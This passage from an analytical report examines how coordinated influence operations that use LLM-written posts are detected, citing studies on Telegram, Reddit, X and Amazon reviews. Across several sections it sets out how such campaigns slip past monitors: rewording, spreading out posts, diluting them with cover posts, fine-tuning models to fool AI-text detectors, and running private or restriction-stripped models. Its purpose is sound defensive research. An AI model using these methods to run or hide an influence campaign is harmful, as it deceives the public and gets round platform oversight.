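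They found better evidence of deception in the pages themselves. In 27 percent of the 2018 networks and 19 percent of the 2019 ones, every member presented itself as nonpolitical, for example as an entertainment page, while sharing political news. This is closer to the narrow sense of coordinated inauthentic behavior, although a gossip page that posts about politics isn't necessarily using a false identity. Rogers and Righetti (2025) conclude in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook* that timed link sharing leaves it unclear when coordination becomes inauthentic.

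An operation can exploit this ambiguity. If the fake fisherman joins a real group opposed to the wind farm and shares its petition, a co-action network will link him to dozens of real residents. An investigator then has to work out which account in the cluster is fake.

### Why takedown labels are weak ground truth

Testing detectors on accounts that platforms have removed leaves out the operations that platforms missed, and it can make the test circular. If a platform found a network because its accounts reposted the same tweets in unison, a detector that looks for such reposting will score well on that network.

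Di Marco and colleagues describe a widely used dataset in which the comparison accounts belong to people who used the same hashtags as an operation at around the same time. This is sensible because the detector must then distinguish between accounts interested in the same subject. But these people are only presumed genuine, and some could belong to operations that nobody has found.

A study that leaves out ordinary accounts can find coordination that disappears when they are included. Earlier studies had reported that the information operations of different states coordinated with each other. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Pantè and others that added ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence of this.

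Iannucci and colleagues' detector outperformed 20 earlier methods on the 26 operations. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Their best median score was 0.62, for reposts, while the best earlier method had 0.39. Both scores are higher than an investigator should expect on an unknown operation, because they relied on information the investigator wouldn't have. The new detector was given the number of the operation's accounts to look for, and each earlier method was scored on whichever of its clusters best matched the right answer.

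Surprisingly, the simplest chance models, which ignore people's daily routines and the spread of viral posts, recovered the operations best. The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that the dataset's compilers collected at most 100 posts from each comparison account, all from the dates of the operation. These accounts therefore seem to have been active only briefly, which makes it less surprising when two of them post close together. A detector may be picking up this difference in how the data was collected. The other explanation is that the operations in the dataset made little effort to blend in with normal posting habits, and that platforms never caught the ones that did.

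## Which signals fail when every post is worded afresh

Schroeder and colleagues expect the variety among a swarm's personas to defeat older coordination detectors. They also expect operators to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements. If this worked, the accounts would share only their goal. Sincere supporters share that goal too, so comparing accounts would no longer expose an operation.

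*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) similarly argues that each message looks organic and the coordination shows up only as a shift in what the whole group thinks. Such a shift could have many other causes, and a platform couldn't tell from it which accounts to remove.

In tests, rewording defeats detectors that look for copied text, but a campaign that pushes the same story several times a day is still easy to find by comparing what its posts mean.

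### Campaigns planted in real data

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided relying on takedown lists by planting their own campaigns in real data. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public Telegram channels, which covered the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts among other subjects. A Telegram channel is a feed that one publisher broadcasts to subscribers, so the detectors compared channels rather than personal accounts. The researchers added fake channels to their copy of the data and posted nothing on Telegram.

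Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one. As cover, it published ten ordinary posts a day about the news. In most campaigns it also published four posts pushing an invented story, such as a claim that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, wrote the text. The 20 campaigns differed in wording, language, timing, links, number of channels, and whether they ran in a calm period or during the June 2025 war. The researchers generated each campaign three times and averaged the results.

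The table gives results for eight campaigns of ten channels each. Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
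| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half in English and half in Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Each channel in its own voice, spread out, wartime | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reworded vague rumor, spread out, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
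| Vague rumor in each channel's own voice, spread out, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the three simplest detectors found only the campaigns that repeated the exact feature it checks. Matching identical text caught every copied campaign but no reworded ones. Scores below 0.5 mean real channels looked more suspicious than fake ones, presumably because real outlets sometimes publish the same news agency report word for word. The synchrony detector worked when channels posted within five minutes of each other and failed when they spread their posts over six hours.

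Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that an operator with an LLM can remove all three signals without giving anything up. This is true of wording but less true of links. The French advertising agency's fake accounts existed partly to bring readers to its news sites, so without links they would have had little to promote.

Comparing words still worked fairly well on reworded campaigns, because a paraphrase of a story about a named relief group usually keeps the group's name. Its score fell to 0.74 for a campaign that spread a vague rumor with no distinctive names, and to 0.63 for a campaign with only five channels.

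Comparing meaning worked far better, because a campaign still has to make the same claim however often an LLM rewords it. The detector used a model that places English and Russian sentences with similar meanings close together, so translation didn't hide a campaign either. The detector scored 1.00 on all 18 campaigns that posted their story four times a day.

### Why quiet campaigns disappear

Posting the story once a day was enough to spoil this result. The reason lies in how the detector turns matching posts into a score:

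tie between two channels = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by A × posts by B)

score of a channel = sum of its five strongest ties

Dividing by the number of posts corrects for channels that publish a lot, but it also means that cover posts dilute a campaign. Suppose that each campaign post matches one post on every other fake channel, and that the cover posts match nothing. Then the scores are roughly:

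four campaign posts and ten cover posts a day: 5 × 4 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.43

one campaign post and ten cover posts a day: 5 × 1 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.45

For comparison, Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the scores of real channels in the first week of July. The median was 0.14, and the top tenth scored above 0.44. A loud campaign scores well above nearly every real channel, while a quiet one falls among the most repetitive tenth. Collecting data for longer wouldn't change these averages, because the number of matches and the number of cover posts would grow at the same rate.

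The score of 0.94 for the reworded quiet campaign makes the detector look better than it is. At that score, the average fake channel still ranks as less suspicious than 6 percent of the real ones, or about 12 of 195. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find, on average, one fake. When each channel also wrote in its own voice, the analyst would find one fake in every thirty channels checked. Comparing meaning did no better than comparing words on that campaign.

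An operator that stays quiet gives up three-quarters of its campaign posts. That would hurt an operation that depends on volume, but it would hardly matter to the fake fisherman, who was going to post mostly about bait anyway.

### Real channels that look coordinated

An investigator can catch more of a quiet campaign by lowering the threshold for flagging a channel. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set it low enough to catch eight of the ten fake channels and counted how many real ones were also flagged. For the loud campaigns, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3 percent of real channels. For the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice, it wrongly flagged 16.6 percent, or about 32 real channels along with the 8 fake ones.

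The errors fell unevenly across political groups. The detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29 percent of those that aggregate open-source intelligence, and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16 percent of pro-Russian channels, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. The channels most often wrongly flagged relay the same few sources, so their posts really are alike.

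The detector that compared words instead of meaning had a different bias. During the war, it wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 percent). The sample is too small for the exact rate to mean much, but a platform that switched detectors could end up silencing a different side.

Even the error rates for loud campaigns may be too high for a large platform, where fake accounts make up a smaller share than the 5 percent in this test. In the earlier example of 1,000 fake accounts among a million, as few as a fifth of the accounts this detector flagged would be fake.

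### Judging accounts and posts separately

Traditional bot detectors classify each account as a bot or a human, without identifying which other accounts share its goal. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li et al., 2024) tested 11 of them on 1,907 real Reddit accounts and 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o-mini. The bots had profiles and activity levels modeled on real users, and they chose which posts to answer in a simulated copy of six news forums.

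One detector that relied on text was right 51 percent of the time, less than the 66 percent it would have scored by calling every account human. One that combined text with profile data scored 68 percent. Detectors that used statistics such as posting frequency scored 71 to 78 percent, compared with 80 to 86 percent on TwiBot-20, an older dataset of Twitter accounts.

The best detector used the network of replies and got 90 percent right, slightly better than its 87 percent on TwiBot-20, so LLM bots didn't defeat every method. But Qiao and colleagues explain that the simulation helped it. They had recorded the real users' comments in advance, so no human ever replied to a bot, and the missing replies made the bots easier to detect. Bots that people do answer matter more, and when the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy fell at first but recovered when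 they reversed more.

Another approach is to look for AI-written text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, compared 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics with tweets from several language models. Some models were used as released, and others were trained further on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets, at a cost of at most $26. The table gives the share of tweets classified correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent.

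| Judge | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o with extra training on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on output from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

As released, GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. The extra training removed most of these differences. It also meant that detectors needed training examples from the exact model that wrote the tweets. Detectors trained on tweets from the released models were only 50 to 56 percent accurate on tweets from the specially trained ones. Even examples from a closely related model were a poor substitute, and an operator with a private model won't supply examples from it.

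More recent results for ordinary AI text are much better. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and another commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including Reddit posts, news articles and research abstracts. Both detectors classified every text correctly. This is consistent with the earlier study, where GPTZero also did well on tweets that GPT-4o wrote from a simple description. Detectors have difficulty with text from models trained to write like the people around them.

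A detector that correctly classifies all 200 human texts in a test could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.5 percent, by a standard rule of thumb (3 ÷ 200). At that rate, it would wrongly flag 15,000 of every million posts that people write.

Even a perfect AI-text detector wouldn't find influence operations by itself, because many genuine users have a model translate or polish their posts. Dawkins and colleagues recommend treating AI text as one piece of evidence among several. The models they tested date from 2024, but the problem should remain as long as operators can train a model privately.

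These methods had already failed on a real botnet. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes fox8, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. AI-text detectors couldn't reliably tell their posts from human ones. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer writes in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) that his group's bot detector, Botometer, failed too. According to Qiao and colleagues, the fox8 researchers identified the accounts from tweets that accidentally exposed them as bots.

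### Reworded replies on X

An operation can reveal a lot about itself even when it varies its wording, as a later network shows. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. The name adapts "copypasta," internet slang for text that people copy and paste widely. These accounts posted many slightly different versions of the same message. Dozens of replies might call the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, "honest" and "transparent" without repeating a sentence.

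The accounts replied to posts by news outlets and influencers, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. Together they averaged 390 posts a day over 90 days, or about one per account. They posted as infrequently as the accounts in the quiet Telegram campaigns, but they posted little except politics, so they had much less unrelated content to hide their political posts.

Alethea says its detection software picked up some of the coordination, mainly from account details and posting behavior, but the varied wording made the rest of the network harder to find. The other clues were mostly careless mistakes:

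- **Account setup.** Most of the accounts dated from a few days on which the operator had created them in batches, with no news event to explain a rush of new users. Many had stolen profile pictures, and some shared the same one.
- **Working hours.** The accounts posted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time and were nearly silent on weekends.
- **Unchecked output.** One account posted what looked like a model's error message, which Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini. Others used the hashtag #Trump2021 or misspelled Leavitt's name.
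- **Contradictions.** One account both praised and attacked the television host Rachel Maddow. When the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein files, some accounts defended the decision while others accused Trump of lying.

A team of paid staff would probably have kept to one position and avoided these contradictions. Alethea suspects the model was picking up opinions from the posts around it. An agent that adapts this way may blend in better but still fail to deliver its operator's message.

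Rewording the posts didn't hide the accounts' creation dates or shared photographs. But a more careful operator could have avoided most of these mistakes, so the case doesn't show that investigators usually catch reworded campaigns. Alethea sells detection software and has no confirmed list of the network's accounts to check its findings against. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, which supports Alethea's conclusion about those accounts.

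### Agents that converge without being told to

The repeated praise for Leavitt may reflect a general tendency of LLM agents. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators who had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from both political sides.

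In one version, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they voted on a shared strategy every five rounds. The researchers ran each version three times.

| Measure | Operators know only the goal | Operators know their teammates | Operators vote on strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning between agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
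| Overlap in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Operators who didn't know that they had teammates still wrote very similar posts and reposted much of the same material. Knowing their teammates barely changed how similar their posts were, but it raised the share of their reposts that boosted other operators from 82 to 96 percent. Someone who gives every agent the same goal may therefore produce the similarity that a meaning-based detector looks for.

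*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the USC team later found consistent results with 500 agents. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said automated campaigns could be "much harder to detect." The researchers said platforms could still detect them by looking at how accounts behave together, even when each post looks organic.

However, the comparison probably makes detection look too easy. The operators all supported one candidate, while the ordinary agents had different backgrounds and disagreed with each other. Forty sincere supporters of the same candidate would also have written similar posts, but the experiment had no such group. The operators were also not told to avoid looking alike, so the result shows what agents do by default and is more useful against careless operators than careful ones.

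### How far simulations carry over

Convergence among fake channels helps a detector only if the innocent channels are more varied. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found this when they moved some of their campaigns into a simulated version of Telegram, where Qwen2.5-72B wrote the posts for 100 of the real channels and 20 official and state media channels replayed their actual posts. Every detector failed. The meaning-based detector's score fell from 1.00 on the reworded campaign in real data to about 0.6 in the simulation. To catch 80 percent of the fake channels, it had to flag more than half of the innocent ones.

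One reason was that the fake channels now published about 45 cover posts a day instead of 10. By the same rough calculation as before, that reduces the campaign's contribution to a channel's score from 1.43 to about 0.40. The more important reason was that innocent channels also looked coordinated to the detector. Their median score was 6.1 in the simulation, compared with 0.14 in the real data, because the simulated channels all used the same model to react to the same news.

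This might be purely a fault of the simulation. About half of its messages concerned the conflict, compared with about a quarter of the real ones, and a simple classifier could easily tell simulated posts from real ones. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis also see it as a warning, because real posts may grow more alike as more people write them with LLMs. The ordinary agents in Orlando and colleagues' experiment also shared a single model, but their posts were much less alike than the operators', so people who use the same model to express different views may still write differently enough for a campaign to stand out.

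The Telegram simulation also revealed a problem that better detectors may not solve. When uninvolved channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them in each run began repeating its story in their own words. The detector then flagged many of these channels as part of the campaign, so a campaign that succeeds in persuading people also creates false positives.

*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng, Carley and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated networks of LLM bots with data on real bots and humans. The simulated networks differed from the real ones in both connections and language. A detector trained on simulated bots might therefore learn to recognize features that real operations lack.

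*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can identify an AI swarm from isolated messages, so researchers need to follow a campaign from planning through exposure to its effects. Its simulation system records each of these steps, with up to 100,000 ordinary users and 10,000 operators. In the main experiments, which had 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 operators, campaigns shifted simulated users' attitudes by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a 10-point scale.

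But the researchers themselves wrote the rule that converts each exposure into a change of attitude, and they say the results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The experiments also didn't test whether a detector could find the operators. The simulator's measure of coordinated posting was exactly 1.0 in every run of the main experiments, so it can't show whether some campaigns hid better than others.

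The campaigns planted in real Telegram data are the best of this evidence because the innocent channels were real. The identical-text detector should fail on other platforms too, since its failure follows from how it works. The meaning-based detector is less certain to succeed elsewhere, because the fake channels had only two weeks of history and never changed their behavior to avoid detection. Real operators may use old accounts and adapt when a platform starts removing them.

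## Which signals remain and who can see them

An LLM can word every post differently, but a campaign still has to push a message through accounts that someone runs, using software that someone writes or rents. People who expect detection to survive argue that these leave traces that an operator can hide only by working more slowly, running a smaller campaign or reaching fewer people. Detectors would then shift from examining what accounts say to examining what they do and what they run on. This argument holds up well for operations that broadcast, but less well for personas that mainly talk to people. Some of the best traces are also visible only to companies that seldom share them.

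### Accounts too valuable to use once

The fake fisherman who spends months talking about bait is expensive to replace, so his operator will want to use him many times. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, built a detector around this incentive and tested it on product reviews. The first step looks for abnormal star ratings and ignores who wrote them. It compares each period's ratings with the spread expected for that product and subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce, so normal periods score about zero on average. Only then does the detector score the reviewers:

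account's score = sum over all periods of (reviews the account wrote × abnormality of that period's ratings)

Posting many reviews doesn't by itself give an account a high score, because its activity in normal periods adds roughly nothing. An account scores high when it repeatedly appears where ratings are abnormal.

Guo and colleagues inserted fake reviews into historical Amazon data. They kept the reviews the same and changed only how many each fake account posted. When each fake account posted few reviews, the detector ranked a fake account as more suspicious than a real one 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. This rose to 80 percent when each fake account posted many.

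Hiding from this detector takes more accounts. A campaign of 1,000 fake reviews needs 100 accounts if each posts ten, but 1,000 if each posts one. Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't cover operators with free, disposable accounts. That gap is serious for product reviews but smaller for personas that need months of preparation.

The bigger problem is that the method works only when the operation distorts an aggregate measure, such as a rating or a ranking. A persona arguing with one resident about a wind farm doesn't change any such measure.

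### What an account does next

In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether investigators could recognize an operator's accounts without reading their posts. They used the histories of 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. For each user, they estimated how often each situation, such as having just received a reply, was followed by each action, such as starting a thread, commenting on someone else's, answering or waiting. They trained one classifier on these estimates and, for comparison, another on the text of the posts.

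The table gives the best macro-F1 score from any version of the action classifier. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the agency's accounts and for ordinary users.

| History available | Actions | Text |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 actions | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| First 50 actions | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 94.9% | 91.2% |

These averages overstate how well both classifiers detect the agency's accounts. They include the F1 score for ordinary users, which must be close to 100 percent because ordinary users outnumber the agency's accounts by about 120 to 1. If the tests kept those proportions, the F1 score for the agency's accounts alone was about 90 percent from actions and 83 percent from text with full histories. After three actions, it was about 83 percent from actions and 49 percent from text.

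The result after three actions is the most useful one, because X's data center accounts posted only about three times before X suspended them, and an account that disappears that early has no time to earn anyone's trust. But false alarms remain a problem. An F1 score of 90 percent could mean that the classifier catches 90 percent of the agency's accounts and that 10 percent of the accounts it flags are innocent. On a platform where 1 account in 1,000 is fake, the same error rates would make nearly half of the flagged accounts innocent.

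The classifier worked because the agency's accounts mostly broadcast. For 50 of them, starting threads made up a median of 85 percent of their actions, compared with about 5 percent for ordinary users. Another 31 mainly commented directly on other people's threads and rarely answered anyone. The classifier consistently missed three accounts, including one whose actions were 78 percent replies. Schneider and colleagues found no clear signs of propaganda in those three, so they may have been cover accounts or accounts that Reddit misidentified.

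A broadcaster could look more ordinary by replying in other people's threads, but it would lose the immediate visibility that comes with starting one. A persona that only replies has no such visibility to lose, so the signal is weakest against the conversational operations that the transformation view predicts.

The study's tests don't establish how much evasion would weaken detection based on an account's actions. The most robust version of the action classifier still scored about 91 percent when 40 percent of the actions were replaced with random ones, but an agent that imitates real users would be harder to catch than one that acts at random. The study also simulated hijacked accounts. When the first half of an account's history came from a genuine user, the action classifier did no better than the text classifier, and its results varied more.

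Timing also gave the agency's accounts away, since a quarter of their actions came within a minute of the previous one, compared with an eighth for ordinary users. An operator can easily add delays, but each account will then post less in a day.

### The software behind the accounts

Twitter used to publish the name of the app used to post each tweet. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examined 496 apps used in 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. Two groups of Internet Research Agency accounts spread the same hoaxes but had no members in common, apparently because the agency had split them up to make detection harder. One group posted through an app called "masss post4" and the other through "masss post5."

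Other app names are harder to interpret. Pote and colleagues found 48 apps, spread across 12 campaigns, whose names consisted of "erased" and a number. They think a company rented these apps out to different operators, but can't confirm it because the apps no longer exist. Twitter may instead have given these names to deleted apps, in which case the similar names would not be evidence of a shared owner.

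The researchers then tested how much app use adds to detection on 26 operations, with ordinary accounts for comparison. They started with five signals: hashtags, links, reposted users, reposted messages and timing. For each pair of accounts, they counted how many signals connected the two more strongly than chance would. An account's score was the highest count among its pairs. Adding app use as a sixth signal raised the median probability of ranking a fake account above a real one from 0.56 to 0.64. Detection improved in every operation except one, but the resulting detector is still poor.

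X has removed the app names from the data it provides, so outsiders can no longer use even this limited signal. Operators can also avoid producing it by giving each group of accounts its own tool, which takes more work, or by posting through the ordinary website. Posting by hand limits how many accounts a person can run, but software that controls a browser largely removes that limit. The operators of the data center campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026).

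Platforms have better evidence than app names. DiResta lists IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts as signals that outside researchers can't see. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Google researchers Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), describes a system for video platforms that starts by looking for related accounts. It also uses a classifier for patterns typical of AI-generated spam, and specially trained LLMs to recognize new kinds of spam. The researchers evaluated the system on 16,250 candidate channels a week and report a false-positive rate below 0.05 percent, or at most about eight innocent channels. The system routes 74 percent of cases automatically, which saves more than 1,100 hours of human review a week.

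That false-positive rate is low enough for the system to be useful on a large platform, but it applies to channels already under suspicion and doesn't measure how many networks the system missed. The targets were also spammers, who have to publish a lot, whereas a political persona could post one video a month.

Hiding the links between accounts costs money for every account added. Some operators already try to hide them. The Malaysian election platform's software, for example, regularly renewed the cookies and IP addresses of its 1,000 or so fake accounts. But one mistake, such as logging in to two personas from the same phone, may connect accounts that have nothing else in common.

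### What adaptation has cost

Operators have already changed their habits on X, according to Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. The company trained classifiers to find pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts that post automatically or misrepresent who runs them, and compared the accounts' behavior in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The accounts' posting volume fell by half, and they posted more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. Operators tended to reuse old accounts instead of creating new ones, and the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country.

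This weakens any detector that relies on round-the-clock posting. But if the operators were trying to avoid detection, they gave up half their output to do it, when the typical account got only one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. Some disguises don't require posting less. For example, OpenAI caught a scam network that appeared to be removing em dashes from its messages because people had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing.

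Two Six Technologies sells detection, so it benefits if customers believe their adversaries are becoming more sophisticated. Its finding that most of the accounts get no traction helps sales less, so it is a little more credible. The fall in posting could have other causes, such as smaller budgets or tighter limits on automated posting.

The study probably understates how well some operators have adapted, because accounts that fooled the classifiers aren't in the data. It also leaves out accounts that comment only on another country's politics and never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, so it wouldn't include a Russian persona that talked only about an American wind farm.

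Despite the changes, an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts each year still had tens of thousands of followers and wrote much of the material that the rest of the network passed on. In 2026, 72 percent of their posts were original, compared with 10 percent across all the fake accounts. To hide this pattern, an operator would have to stop using its other accounts to boost the few that people read.

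### What an AI provider can see

Nobody can see a whole operation. The table shows who can usually see each part of one.

| Trace | AI provider | Social media platform | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, instructions and drafts | Yes, if the operator enters them into its model | No | Only from a leak |
| Public posts | Only by searching for them | Yes, on its own service | Yes, if the platform allows it |
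| Logins and devices | For its own customers | For its own users | Only if a company shares them |
| Private messages | If its model writes or translates them | Depends on encryption | Only from someone in the conversation |

A platform first encounters an operation when the operators create accounts or start posting. An AI provider may see it earlier, while they are still choosing targets and writing instructions, and so have a chance to stop it before anyone sees a post. Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation is live.

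Providers can look for coordination among their own customers, much as platforms do. The Bangladeshi operator spread his work over 29 Claude accounts, but his software repeatedly requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The operator working for the United Arab Emirates reused one file of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In the operation linked to the MEK, the participants didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but they used the same playbook in all of their workspaces.

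Anthropic points out that people who work from shared instructions don't need to coordinate or even know one another. In that case the instruction file links them, and the model provider may be the only outsider who can see it. An operator could have a model reword the file for each account, but the provider could then compare instructions by meaning, as the best Telegram detector did with posts.

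Operators also give LLM providers information that would help a platform detect them. One work report from the data center campaign recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the activity of different accounts separate, so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. These precautions could defeat detection based on co-action networks, but the operators revealed them to the provider by asking ChatGPT to polish the report. They also had it extract usernames and turn them into X and YouTube links, which can give the provider a list of accounts to investigate.

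A single request rarely identifies an operation, since requests to translate a post or build a website are usually innocent. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across many requests. Even these patterns can be misleading, because an honest marketing agency might also ask for 50 versions of the same message. The Kenyan operator used one template for both politics and shops.

### How tips travel

Because operators use several services, companies often depend on clues from others. Anthropic found the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group. A direct competitor tipped off OpenAI about the Kenyan operator. Providers also pass technical clues to platforms. In the French agency's case, Anthropic shared a list of about 70 apparently independent news sites and their X accounts, along with a deployment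 identifier that tied the sites to one account.

A tip like this can save a platform from inferring coordination from behavior. It may name accounts that have never posted the same link or followed the same schedule. An operator who wanted to avoid such a tip would have to withhold account names, web addresses and plans from the model, and would lose much of its help with office work.

But the companies decide what to share and when. OpenAI says operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so if one company keeps its findings to itself, the others may see too little of an operation to recognize it.

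### Models that operators run themselves

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer never sees the requests, so it has none of the signals available to a provider that hosts its model, and it can't ban the user.

Serious operators already use such models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the Russian network CopyCop, which sometimes left its prompts in its articles, now generates content with models it hosts itself, likely including two versions of Meta's Llama 3 modified to remove restrictions on what they will write. OpenAI reports that the Chinese "cyber special operations" also relied on locally run models.

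The cost of hardware and maintenance is not much of an obstacle for the operator, nor is the fact that a small model may write less well than the best commercial ones. CopyCop's models have 8 billion parameters, so they can run on a single good graphics card. In the levers experiments, a model of about that size became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once the researchers added a second model to pick its replies.

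Running a private model hides only the text generation. CopyCop still needed more than 200 websites, which investigators could find. Some operators also keep using commercial models for other work. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operations from status reports that someone asked ChatGPT to edit.

As more operators run their own models, providers' disclosures will become less representative of influence operations. If the most careful groups are the first to switch, the cases providers disclose will look clumsier each year, even if influence operations as a whole are improving.

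### Private conversations

Outside researchers have almost nothing to compare when messages are private. But the company that carries the messages can usually see which accounts contact many strangers and how often they get replies, even if encryption prevents it from reading the messages.

Those counts could expose a large operation. At the reply rates assumed earlier, an operator who approached people by private message would need to send a million opening messages to get 3,000 real conversations. Sending them from 1,000 accounts, each contacting ten strangers a day, would take 100 days, and 99 of every 100 messages would go unanswered. To look more normal, the operator would have to slow down, buy more accounts or find people more likely to reply. Salespeople and political canvassers also write to strangers who ignore them, so a low reply rate is a reason to investigate an account but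 doesn't prove that it belongs to such an operation.

The people who receive the messages can report them, but only if they suspect something, and the contacts of the impersonated Iranian activist apparently didn't. Anthropic found that operation through its own investigation because the operator was using Claude, which let Anthropic see both the instruction to impersonate the activist and the conversations that followed. If the operator had used a private model, detection would have depended on Telegram, the contacts, or the activist himself hearing about the conversations held in his name.

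A small operation that uses a private model and a stolen identity also sends few messages to strangers, since its targets already know the person it impersonates. It may therefore be almost undetectable from outside, but it can reach only the people who trust that person.

### X's takedown

X's August 2026 announcement shows that the public may learn little even when a platform detects a network. X said that the 200 accounts posting about AI and energy could manipulate a "legitimate debate," according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no further detail about the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts, or what the rest of the network's roughly 200,000 accounts were doing.

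Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that X named none of the 200 accounts. Darren Linvill could trace some of them only because X's screenshots happened to include the hashtag #capacityauction, and he found fewer than a third. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in its June report on the data center campaign, which suggests that the two companies found parts of the same operation.

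X seems to have detected the accounts quickly, but its announcement came seven months after the posts that Linvill found. By then the accounts had become part of a political argument about whether opposition to data centers was genuine.

Twitter used to give researchers the posts themselves. On October 26, 2022, it shared those from six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at that year's midterm elections. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis six days later, a week before the vote. It showed that most of the tweets had no likes. X's announcement did not include this kind of information, so a Clemson researcher had to work it out himself.

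### The loss of outside monitors

The Stanford group published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, then shut down under political pressure, according to DiResta, who worked there. The US government also defunded the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda.

Critics say these bodies helped the government suppress Americans' speech. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, has accused the center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the election project that supposedly acted as the proxy, replies that the center sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The project thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and none included a request to remove anything. She has a stake in the dispute, but her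 figures come from documents that a congressional critic of the project released.

The loss has made it harder to connect evidence from different platforms. The Washington Post reported in early 2024 that X had largely withdrawn from the industry's sharing arrangements. The Stanford group later found that accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X. Comparing such lists requires access to both, but no new detection method.

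Some of this capacity may return. Shortly after Rogers released the documents about the center, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to analyze foreign propaganda and map networks of bots. But a group that reports to the government would be a poor substitute for an independent one when the government has its own view of a campaign, as it did with data centers.

### Access to platform data

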